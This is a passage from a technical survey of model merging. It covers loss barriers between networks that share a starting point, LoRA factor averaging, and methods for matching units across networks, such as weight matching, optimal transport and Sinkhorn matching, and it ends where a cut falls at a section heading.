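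They also merged with a rule called Model Stock instead of a plain average. It multiplies the average update in each layer by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two updates. If the updates are at right angles, c is zero and the rule returns the pretrained weights, so a poor result for such pairs is partly due to the method. Overall, the evidence suggests that diversity helps among networks of similar quality that are linearly connected, but that low alignment can also be a sign that a training run went wrong.

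### Splitting and averaging the training of language models

Developers of language models also average copies during training, so that groups of machines can work in parallel without constant communication. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo, one such method for pretraining. Each worker receives the current model, trains its own copy for H steps and sends back the changes to its weights. The method averages these changes, uses the result to update the shared model, and starts the next round. Each round therefore spawns new copies from the same weights, and they have only H steps to drift apart.

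A larger H reduces communication but gives the copies more time to diverge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that increasing H from 100 to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million weights but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model also trained on a different dataset, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Other methods average only once, at the end of training. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) divides a collection of instruction datasets into groups and fine-tunes one copy of a model on each group, without communication between the copies. It then averages the copies, weighting each by the number of tokens (word pieces) it trained on. *Limite 1B* (2026), which presents a small language model, trains three copies of one pretrained checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, with different data orders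 and learning rates. The equal-weight average of the three, called a uniform soup, solved more problems on a mathematics test than any of the three copies or the original checkpoint.

Huang and colleagues asked whether several short runs are a better use of computing power than one long run. They studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning when a model learns from specialized data and a single run eventually stops improving. Their model has 7.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. They trained three branches from one checkpoint with different data orders or training settings, averaged the best few checkpoints within each branch, and then averaged the branches.

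With the same total number of training tokens, this method scored 68.72 on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 68.55 for the best average of checkpoints from one long run. Averaging only the final checkpoints of the branches scored 68.43, so branching alone didn't help. Giving each branch the full number of tokens tripled the amount of training and raised the score to 68.96. The advantage stayed about the same after identical fine-tuning.

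These gains are small, and adding branches brought diminishing returns. The best score was 68.79 with two full-length branches and 69.08 with five. Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two kinds of random error. Averaging checkpoints from one run cancels the fluctuations along that run, but each run also has a persistent deviation, which only averaging across runs can reduce. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that all the branches share. Making the branches more different reduces this shared error only up to a point, because a merged model can be worse than its members if their training settings differ too much.

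## When do networks with a shared starting point still fail to average?

A shared start usually keeps the units of two networks in matching roles, but matching roles are not always enough for averaging to work. The networks may begin training separately while training is still unstable. Fine-tuning may lead copies of one pretrained network to different solutions, or teach them tasks that conflict when the copies are averaged. With LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method, people sometimes average the wrong numbers. Reordering the units fixes few of these failures, apparently because the units are mostly in the right order already.

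### A change to a single weight

Frankle and colleagues' spawning experiments show that a different data order can drive two copies of an untrained network apart, but not how small a difference is enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They spawned pairs of copies at various points in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both on the same examples, in the same order and with the same random changes to the images. Without the weight change, the finished copies were exactly identical.

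In their main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They disturbed the weights either in the direction of one extra training step or in a random direction, and measured the size of each disturbance relative to the network's random starting weights. They then computed the training loss at 11 points on the line between the finished copies and calculated the weighted form of the barrier from those losses.

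At the very start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights was enough to cause a large barrier. Applying it to only one of about a million weights still caused a barrier. This change is smaller than the differences ordinary hardware introduces when its arithmetic is not exactly reproducible, so two runs with the same seed may also drift apart unless the software forces the hardware to repeat its calculations exactly.

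This sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances left much lower barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps). Halfway through training, only a disturbance 10% the size of the starting weights left any barrier.

Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start also made the networks more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped more, but didn't remove the barrier after a disturbance at the very start of training. Networks trained with the Adam algorithm were less stable than those trained with SGD. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

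If the disturbed copy learned the same features in a different order, reordering its units should lower the barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried this with weight matching, which pairs units with similar weights, but the barrier didn't fall. Weight matching does at least partly lower the barrier between networks with different random starting weights, so its complete failure here suggests that the order of the units is not the problem. They can't rule out that a better method would find a useful reordering.

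The activations support the same conclusion. The higher the barrier between two copies, the less similar their last hidden layers were, as measured by a version of CKA, which ignores the order of units. An ensemble of the two ResNet copies also became more accurate as their activations grew less alike, as expected if the copies had learned different things.

Copies with the same starting weights probably keep most of their units in place, which would explain both results. The barrier between the copies would then come mainly from differences in the features they learn, which matching units can't remove.

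### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues ran the same test on fine-tuning. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining was about as unstable as training from random weights, but fine-tuning from a late checkpoint was very stable. A 1% disturbance at the beginning of fine-tuning left a barrier of 0.00 in one transfer direction and 0.01 in the other.

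Even so, the copies had moved apart. In the CIFAR-10 runs, they ended about 39 apart after a disturbance of 0.001% and about 40 apart after one a thousand times larger. Two fine-tuned networks can therefore be a substantial distance apart with no barrier between them.

More pretraining didn't always help. The researchers used MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of the language model BERT that includes checkpoints saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five text classification tasks. On two of them, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), the fully pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. It was also the most accurate after fine-tuning. On QNLI, accuracy rose with pretraining from 84% to 89% to 91%.

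They found the same trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They started from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and the later checkpoints gave higher barriers.

Vision networks can have this problem too. When an image transformer had an extra round of training on ImageNet before being fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, its barriers were about ten times as high as those of the same model without it. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained network can fit its pretraining data too closely and become brittle. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

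Distance in weight space was also a poor guide to the barrier for language models. The barrier rose steadily with the distance between the copies for ResNet-20, but had little or no relationship to it for BERT.

### Fine-tuned BERT models in separate basins

Three years earlier, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, had found barriers between fine-tuned BERT models without adding any disturbance. They compared many fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained BERT, with three tasks:

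- 100 models trained on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- 100 models trained on QQP, which asks whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing
- 48 models trained on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable

Networks trained on the same task differed only in their random seed. For MNLI and QQP, the seed set both the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. This layer is new because BERT's pretraining doesn't include these labels. For CoLA, the seed set only the order of the data.

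For each pair of models, the researchers computed the loss on 512 examples at intervals of a tenth along the line between them. They then took the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap. Unlike a single barrier for the whole line, this measure detects a bump in the middle of a line that dips elsewhere. Finally, they grouped the models so that the gaps within each group were small.

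On MNLI, the models fell into two groups, the smaller containing 12 models. Models in the same group were generally well connected, while lines between the groups crossed a clear barrier. The groups also generalized differently on part of HANS, a collection of sentence pairs built to mislead models that only compare words. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" shares its main words with "The dog scared the cat" but doesn't follow from it.

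| Training task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | CoLA, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | CoLA from other sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

PAWS-QQP contains question pairs with rearranged words, so it also penalizes models that ignore word order. The correlation for CoLA measures agreement with the correct labels.

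The smaller MNLI group behaved almost as if each sentence were an unordered set of words. The larger group paid more attention to sentence structure, though it still got about 70% of the word-overlap pairs wrong. It also tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any hypothesis that formed a complete phrase of the first sentence.

The MNLI result is the strongest of the three. For QQP, the groups differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more clearly, so they may differ more in general quality than in their use of word order. For CoLA, the smaller group is a single model out of 48, which is too few to establish a pattern, although that model did better than the others on sentences from other sources.

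Longer fine-tuning doesn't bring the groups together. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models during training and found that those near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those near the center of either group moved closer to that center.

The new output layer seems to matter. In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the output layer, with the rest of BERT frozen, before fine-tuning the whole network, and the gaps shrank sharply and the clear split disappeared. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should reach roughly the same output layer before the rest of the network starts to change. Different random output layers can't be the only cause, however, because the CoLA outlier appeared when only the order of the data varied.

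The choice of pretrained model also matters. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When fine-tuned on MNLI, it showed gaps similar in size to BERT's, but no clear groups.

Juneja and colleagues tested whether reordering would connect the groups by applying the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to the units within each attention head, a part of a transformer layer that gathers information from other words. The best match left every unit where it was. Kwok and colleagues got the same result for BERT and for image transformers. This makes sense if fine-tuning changes each unit only slightly, because each unit is then most similar to its own counterpart in the other copy. A reordering that lowers the barrier might still exist, since the matching methods look for similar units rather than searching directly for a low loss, but these experiments give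 no evidence of one.

### Language models trained by different methods

Larger language models usually stay connected to the model they came from. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models, which only continue text, with versions post-trained to be assistants. There was no barrier on the line between the two versions for Qwen2.5 at two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The loss on text fell steadily from the post-trained model to the base model, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 lower.

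Averaging failed in two cases in the same work. In Llama-3.2-1B, interpolating one block of layers at a time gave a loss barrier of about 0.15 for the first block and 2.76 for the last, while the loss stayed flat for the third through second-last blocks. The second case involved Coder-1.5B and Math-1.5B, which are versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B pretrained further on specialized data. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 on the line between either of them and the base model. A rise of 6.7 divides the probability of the correct next token by about 800 on average.

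Continued pretraining can be much longer than ordinary fine-tuning, so units may have had time to change roles. Reordering the units would help only if the old features survived in new positions. It is less likely to help with Llama-3.2-1B, because if units had changed order throughout the network, the middle blocks would probably have been affected too.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a model with LoRA on math problems: supervised training on worked solutions, offline GRPO (reinforcement learning on stored answers), RIFT, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers interpolated between the resulting updates and measured the loss on the correct final answer when it directly followed the question.

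As the weights were interpolated from the supervised model to the GRPO model, the loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93, and from GRPO to RIFT it fell steadily to 2.25. The researchers interpret this as a single basin containing all three models. Between RIFT and DPO, the loss climbed steeply past the midpoint, to 8.64. Part of this increase is due to the measure, because the DPO model is unlikely to give a bare answer at once. Its correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for the supervised model. The researchers still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. Reordering feedforward units couldn't repair it, because LoRA changed only the attention layers.

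Song and Zheng's general explanation for such cases is that very different training procedures can lead models into separate "sub-basins" inside the region around the pretrained model. This explanation fits the DPO result but doesn't predict which procedures will make averaging fail.

### Averaging models that learned different tasks

Averages of models fine-tuned on different tasks often perform badly, and a barrier isn't necessarily the reason. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) reports results for seven language tasks, with one fine-tuned model per task.

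| Task | Model fine-tuned on it | Pretrained model | Plain average of all seven | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 76.8 | 30.9 | 55.0 | 69.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.2 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | 80.4 | 31.4 | 51.0 | 70.1 |
| QQP | 89.6 | 63.2 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 33.0 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| QNLI | 88.3 | 49.2 | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| RTE | 65.3 | 52.7 | 44.8 | 47.3 |

On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the average barely improved on the pretrained model, and on RTE it was worse. Much of this is dilution, because the plain average adds only one seventh of each model's changes to the pretrained weights. The last column shows Task Arithmetic, which adds up the same changes but multiplies the sum by a tuned constant instead of one seventh. This raised the SST-2 score from 52.5 to 82.0. The remaining gap of about nine points is a better indication of how much the changes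 for different tasks interfere with each other.

Training each model for longer can make the average worse. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models on math, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety. The plain average of the five did best when each had trained for a quarter to three quarters of its optimal length. At five times the optimal length, the average had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, and up to 45 points on math. It also did poorly on safety. With the 4-billion-weight models, the average refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, compared with up to 68.5% for a merge using TIES, which drops the smallest weight changes and averages only the remaining ones that agree in sign with the majority.

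The barriers between these models, described in the previous section, were only moderate, so separate basins are unlikely to explain the large losses in accuracy. The researchers attribute the losses to changes specific to one model, which a plain average mixes into the result.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found a different pattern when they fine-tuned all the weights of T5, an older language model, on seven tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps. The plain average leveled off at 65.2% after 1,024 steps, far below the 81.9% that the individual models reached on their own tasks. The other merging methods, including Task Arithmetic and TIES, did best after 256 steps and then lost at least 2.4 points, even though the individual models kept improving. Late in training, the individual models mostly memorized a small number of difficult examples, and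 the merged model forgot most of these.

Longer training hurt LoRA models more than fully fine-tuned ones in this work, which may explain why the plain average declined in one study and not in the other. Their results conflict more directly on TIES, which improved with extra training for Qwen and got worse for T5. The Qwen models were larger and had LoRA updates of higher rank, and Horoi and colleagues found that a higher rank reduces the damage.

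Reordering the units doesn't fix these failures. The models start with their units in the same order and change them only moderately. Averaging fails because their changes to the same units conflict or become diluted.

### Averaging the two factors of a LoRA update

LoRA has a symmetry of its own that can ruin an average even when two models are identical. It freezes a layer's pretrained weight table W₀ and adds an update, the product of two thin tables:

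W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With rank r = 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the two factors together have only 65,536. (A constant usually multiplies BA, but it makes no difference here.)

Many pairs of factors give the same update. As *W2T* (2026) proves, one can replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A for any invertible r-by-r table G, because

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

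With r = 1 and a single input and output, B and A are numbers. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the update BA = 1. Averaging the factors gives (0, 0), so the update becomes 0. Averaging the products gives ½(1 + 1) = 1, which is correct. Averaging factors that differ only in scale instead makes the update too large, as also happens with rescaled ReLU units.

With r = 2, G can be a rotation. Suppose the correct update is the 2-by-2 identity matrix. One adapter (a pair of factors) stores it as two identity matrices, and the other stores it as a rotation by an angle θ and the inverse of that rotation. Averaging the factors then gives the correct update multiplied by (1 + cos θ)/2, which is the whole update when θ is 0, half of it at 90 degrees and nothing at 180 degrees.

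Such mismatches can arise in ordinary training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that Adam preserves sign flips and reorderings of the r columns of B and the matching rows of A, and that SGD preserves all rotations. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A random, and A and −A are equally likely starting points. Two runs that start from A and −A and see the same data therefore learn the same update with opposite factors, as in the example of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the runs share one A and keep it frozen, as in the variant LoRA-FA, the problem disappears because the average of B₁A and B₂A is ½(B₁ + B₂)A.

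For two different adapters, averaging the factors gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

while averaging the products gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The factor average halves the weight of each adapter's own update and adds two cross terms that belong to neither adapter. With an unequal mixing share, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out, the adapters' own updates get weights of λ² and (1 − λ)² instead of λ and 1 − λ.

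The drop in performance varies in practice. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging A and B separately lowered performance by more than 10% on average, and Horoi and colleagues advise against it. However, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges models to suit individual users, still averages the factors separately by default.

*Mostly Reading* (2026) separates the two sources of damage, underweighted updates and cross terms. Averaging the factors of N adapters gives each adapter's own update a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N, which is 1/64 instead of 1/8 for eight adapters. Dividing each summed factor by √N instead of N restores the correct weight, so the result differs from product merging only by the cross terms. With this correction, factor merging did about as well as product merging for adapters trained on documents. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it scored 0.009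 higher (95% interval for the difference −0.020 to +0.038). But on eight image tasks, the cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points.

Reordering the columns of B and the rows of A can repair a factor average only if the adapters differ in nothing but that order. Sign flips and rotations need a different correction. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) rotates each adapter's factors to align with those of a reference adapter, then averages them. The rotation leaves each adapter's update unchanged, but cross terms remain if the adapters change the layer in different directions.

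Averaging the products needs no alignment, because the product is the same however it is factored. But the average of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16, so it may not fit into one rank-8 adapter. This isn't a problem if the average is added directly to the pretrained weights.

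## How are the units of two networks matched?

Reordering units does little for fine-tuned networks, whose units mostly keep the same roles. For networks trained from different seeds, it is the main way to make averaging work, but a good ordering is hard to find among the astronomically many possible ones. Practical methods measure how well each unit of B fits each position in A, then search for the ordering with the best total fit. They differ mainly in whether they judge fit by the units' activations, their weights, or the loss of the averaged network.

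### Comparing activations

Activation matching assumes that two units with the same role respond to the same inputs. For one hidden layer of d units, Ainsworth and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Feed the same n inputs to A and B and record the layer's activations in two tables, Zᴬ and Zᴮ, with a row for each unit and a column for each input.
2. Compute the similarity table S = Zᴬ(Zᴮ)ᵀ. The entry in row i and column j multiplies the activations of A's unit i and B's unit j for each input and adds up the products.
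3. Pick d entries of S, one in each row and one in each column, with the largest possible total.
4. Wherever the pick includes row i and column j, move B's unit j to position i, along with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

The pick in step 3 defines a permutation matrix P, which has a 1 at each chosen entry. It also brings the two sets of activations as close together as reordering allows, because

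‖Zᴬ − PZᴮ‖² = ‖Zᴬ‖² + ‖Zᴮ‖² − 2 · (total of the chosen entries)

and the first two terms are the same for every ordering.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, the same problem as giving each of d workers one of d jobs. Taking the best pair first doesn't solve it. Suppose the similarities for a layer of two units are:

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A's unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

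The best single pair scores 0.9, but choosing it leaves the other two units in a pair that scores 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A's first unit with its second-best match instead lets both pairs score 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Exact methods, such as the Hungarian algorithm, find the best total without trying every ordering. Their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, which is manageable for layers of several hundred units.

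Each layer can be matched separately, because the order of the units in one layer doesn't affect the activations in the next. The method therefore needs only one pass through the training data, and a small sample may be enough. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, used 100 to 400 images for a related method, and even 25 gave better results than averaging without matching. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried correlations in place of the sums of products in step 2, which worked equally well.

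### Comparing weights

Weight matching needs no data at all. If two first-layer units have the same incoming weights and bias, they compute the same feature, so units with similar weights are natural partners. Extended to the whole network, this idea becomes a search for the reordering of B that lies closest to A in weight space. Minimizing that distance is the same as maximizing

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_(L−1)ᵀ⟩

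where L is the number of weight tables and ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies the corresponding entries of two tables and adds up the products.

Each layer's ordering appears in two neighboring terms, so the orderings can't be chosen independently. A second-layer unit has one incoming weight for each first-layer unit. The incoming weights of two second-layer units, one from each network, can therefore be compared only if the first-layer units are in the same order in both networks. The best order for the first layer in turn depends on its outgoing weights, which can be compared only if the second-layer units are in the same order.

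With one hidden layer, there is only one ordering of units to choose, and finding the best one is an ordinary assignment problem. With two or more, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is expected to always find the best matching. Ainsworth and colleagues proved this by showing that any such method would also solve the quadratic assignment problem, an NP-hard problem of placing facilities so that the busiest routes are short. Their proof also rules out an efficient method that guarantees a matching arbitrarily close to the best one, unless P = NP.

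They therefore settle for a good ordering. If every ordering except P_ℓ stays fixed, the terms that contain P_ℓ reduce to a single similarity table, and the best P_ℓ is the solution of a linear assignment problem. The algorithm repeats this for one layer after another:

```
set P₁, …, P_(L−1) to the identity        (B keeps its order)
repeat
    for each hidden layer ℓ, in random order
        S  ←  W_ℓᴬ P_(ℓ−1) (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ  +  (W_(ℓ+1)ᴬ)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) W_(ℓ+1)ᴮ
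        P_ℓ ←  best assignment for S
until no ordering changes
```

The first part of S compares incoming weights, and the second compares outgoing weights. P₀ and P_L, the orderings of the inputs and outputs, are always the identity.

The algorithm always stops, because every change raises the total and there are finitely many orderings. But it can stop at an ordering that no change to a single layer would improve, even though changing several layers at once would. The result can then depend on the random order in which the algorithm updates the layers. In *C2M3*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) ran the algorithm with nine different seeds on the same pair of trained networks, and the averaged network's test accuracy ranged from 60% to 67%.

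A simple check is to shuffle a network's units and see whether the algorithm can undo the shuffle. In a handful of such tests, Ainsworth and colleagues recovered the original order exactly after three or four passes over the layers. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (*Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, 2022) ran the check on 50 networks for each combination of depth and type of weights. Weight matching sometimes left a few units misplaced, especially in shallow networks with untrained, random weights.

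### Why one pass through the layers is not enough

Earlier weight-based methods, including one version of Singh and Jaggi's, matched units in a single pass through the layers from input to output, comparing only incoming weights. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a small case where this fails. The example here uses their networks with specific numbers.

Both networks have two hidden layers of two units and receive a positive input x. In both, the first hidden layer multiplies x by 1 and by 1.01. From there on, A uses its first units and B uses its second units:

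| | Second hidden layer, unit 1 | Second hidden layer, unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × first unit | 0.01 × second unit | unit 1 only |
| B | 0 × first unit | 1 × second unit | unit 2 only |

Network A therefore computes x, and network B computes 1.01x. Since the incoming weights of the first hidden layer are the same in both networks, a single pass does not reorder any units, and the midpoint computes about 0.505x.

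Weight matching also uses outgoing weights. If it starts with the first hidden layer, it changes nothing there on the first pass. In the second hidden layer, the output weights show that A's unit 1 and B's unit 2 have the same role, so the method swaps B's units. That swap makes it better to swap B's units in the first hidden layer too, which the method does on the next pass. The midpoint then computes 1.005x. Information about a unit's role comes from later layers, and it takes several passes to reach the earlier ones.

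The same effect appears in large networks. For two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, Singh and Jaggi's weight-based method gave an average with 1.38% accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm reached 51.01% when it ran until nothing changed, but only 7% after a single pass. For two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller, 85.98% against 86.57%.

### Residual connections and other constraints

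So far each hidden layer has had its own ordering, but this is not always possible in a ResNet. Each block of layers adds its output F(z) to its input z and passes the sum to the next block, which does the same. This running total is called the residual stream.

Addition combines units by position, so unit 7 of F(z) is added to unit 7 of z. If both follow the same ordering P, the sum comes out correctly reordered:

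Pz + PF(z) = P(z + F(z))

If F(z) followed a different ordering Q, then Pz + QF(z) would add unrelated units together, and B would no longer compute the same function. All layers that add to the same stream must therefore share one ordering, and every layer that reads from the stream must have its incoming weights rearranged to match. Layers inside a block whose outputs never enter the stream directly can still have their own orderings.

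In weight matching, the shared ordering appears in the terms of all these layers, so the method adds their similarity tables together and chooses a single assignment for all of them. This can force a compromise, because B's unit 12 may be the best partner for A's unit 7 in an early block but not in a late one. Ainsworth and colleagues' software handles residual connections, but Guerrero Peña and colleagues' implementation did not, so they reordered only the linear layers of a ResNet-18.

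Some designs leave even less freedom to reorder units. ConvNeXt, an image classifier, relies heavily on depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. Surprisingly few orderings of its units preserve its function, and Ainsworth and colleagues list it among the known cases where their methods fail. Group normalization, which rescales activations in groups of neighboring units, should cause a similar problem because moving a unit to another group changes the result, but they did not test this. Layer normalization avoids the problem because it treats all the units of a layer together.

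### Learning the ordering from the loss

Similar activations or weights suggest that the average will work but don't guarantee it. A more direct approach is to search for the ordering of units that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. Gradient descent can't do this by itself because it makes small adjustments, and an ordering can't be changed gradually.

Ainsworth and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training with discrete choices. They keep a freely adjustable list of weights, B̃, which starts as a copy of A. Each training step has three parts:

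1. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B that is closest to B̃.
2. Average this reordered B with A, and compute the midpoint's loss on a batch of data.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss for the reordered B, but apply it to B̃ as though the two were the same.

The name comes from the last part, where the gradient passes straight through the discrete choice of ordering. As B̃ moves, a different ordering eventually becomes the closest, which changes the midpoint. Because B̃ starts at A, the first step gives the weight matching solution, and later steps are meant to improve on it.

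This method gave the best averages of the three that Ainsworth and colleagues tested, but only by a small margin, and every step includes a full weight matching search. Guerrero Peña and colleagues observed that the loss can be low at the midpoint but higher on either side of it, because the method measures the loss only there. They suggest measuring it at a new random mixing proportion in every step instead.

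### Soft matching by optimal transport

All these methods pair units one to one, which is impossible when the layers have different widths. Singh and Jaggi instead use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving piles of earth into holes with the least total work. To align B with A, they treat each unit in a layer of B as a pile and each position in A's layer as a hole. The piles are all the same size, and so are the holes. The distance from a pile to a hole is the distance between the two units, measured on their activations or incoming weights.

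Optimal transport produces a plan, a table showing how much of each unit in one network is assigned to each unit in the other. If the layers are equally wide, at least one optimal plan matches each unit to a single unit. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes these one-to-one matchings as the corners of the space of possible plans. When the widths are equal, the version of optimal transport that compares activations does the same as activation matching.

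Suppose instead that a layer has two units in B and three in A. Each of B's units supplies ½, and each of A's three positions takes ⅓. An optimal plan might fill the first position from B's unit 1 and the third from B's unit 2. The middle position then takes the remaining ⅙ from each unit, so it receives their average. Unlike reordering B's units, averaging them can change what B computes.

Blending makes it possible to combine networks of different sizes. Singh and Jaggi removed 90% of the channels in one layer of a VGG-11, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 81.5%. They then fused the original network into the smaller one, without any data or further training, and accuracy rose to 89.4%. They also trained one digit classifier on the 4s and a tenth of the other images, and a second on the rest, which included no 4s. The two networks scored 89.78% and 87.35% on the full test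 set, and the fused network scored 93.11%.

The method works through the layers once, from input to output, because a joint search over all of them would take too long. As a result, the weight-based version has the weakness described above. Fusing six VGG-11 networks took about 15 seconds on one GPU.

### Sinkhorn matching

Guerrero Peña and colleagues use soft orderings as one stage of the search. They replace each layer's permutation matrix with a matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The entries of this matrix can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them.

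The Sinkhorn operator produces this table from a table of scores. It divides every score by a constant τ and applies the exponential function, which makes all the entries positive. Then it alternately rescales the rows and the columns so that each sums to 1. Guerrero Peña and colleagues use 20 rounds of rescaling.

For the two-unit table at the beginning of this section, the operator with τ = 1 gives a share of 0.57 to the pairing that totals 1.6 and 0.43 to the pairing that totals 1.0. With τ = 0.1, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05. As τ shrinks, the soft table approaches the best assignment.

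Calculating gradients through every round of rescaling would take a lot of computation, so the method calculates them directly from the final result, using a formula from *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (Eisenberger, Toker and colleagues, 2022). Gradient descent can then adjust the orderings of all layers together to minimize any differentiable quantity, such as the distance between the weights, the loss at the midpoint, or the loss at random points on the line.

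Guerrero Peña and colleagues used Sinkhorn matching to minimize the distance between weights, and it undid every shuffle in the recovery test where weight matching had sometimes failed. They attribute this to adjusting all layers at once. Sinkhorn matching generally needs more memory than methods based on linear assignment.

### How the methods compare

Guerrero Peña and colleagues also compared several of these methods on pairs of feedforward networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average loss barrier over 50 pairs and the data and computation each method needs.

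| Method | Data needed | Computation | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | none | none | 1.23 |
| Weight matching | none | seconds to minutes | 0.27 |
| Sinkhorn, weight distance | none | gradient descent, more memory | 0.19 |
| Straight-through estimator | training data with labels | a training loop with a matching search at each step | 0.15 |
| Sinkhorn, loss at random points | training data with labels | gradient descent, more memory | 0.06 |
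| Sinkhorn, midpoint loss | training data with labels | gradient descent, more memory | 0.05 |

Methods that use the loss did better than methods that use only weights, and Sinkhorn matching did better than the earlier method with the same goal. But the networks were small, and the inventors of Sinkhorn matching ran the comparison. They did not include activation matching or optimal transport, which both need inputs but no labels. Optimal transport can also work from weights alone. Ainsworth and colleagues found that activation matching and weight matching gave similar results, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster. It took 3 seconds for a digit classifier with three hidden layers, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width.

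Weight matching works surprisingly well given how little closer it brings the networks. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that it reduced the distance between them by about 7% for widened VGG-11 and ResNet-20 classifiers, and by 18% to 20% for small feedforward networks. For VGG-11, an estimate based on the remaining distance and the curvature of the loss gave a barrier of about 3, but the measured barrier was 0.035.

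One explanation of how weight matching works uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. Reordering units changes the directions but not the strengths, which are already almost the same in networks trained from different seeds. Weight matching mainly lines up the directions of the strongest pairs. Activations entering a hidden layer lie mostly along these directions, so lining them up makes the layers' outputs similar even though most of the weights still differ. Activation matching lines up the directions in much the same way.

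Searching for an ordering with a low midpoint loss can lower the barrier without bringing the networks closer together. For VGG-11, the distance between the networks was 799.5 before reordering and 799.8 after, and their strong directions remained almost unrelated, yet the barrier fell to 0.06. The ordering suits that pair but doesn't put similar features in the same positions. Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C separately to a third network, A, then interpolated between B and C without matching them to each other. The barrier was smaller with weight matching than with the loss-based search. Weight matching therefore looks better for merging several networks, even though the loss-based methods are stronger for two.

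### Matching three or more networks

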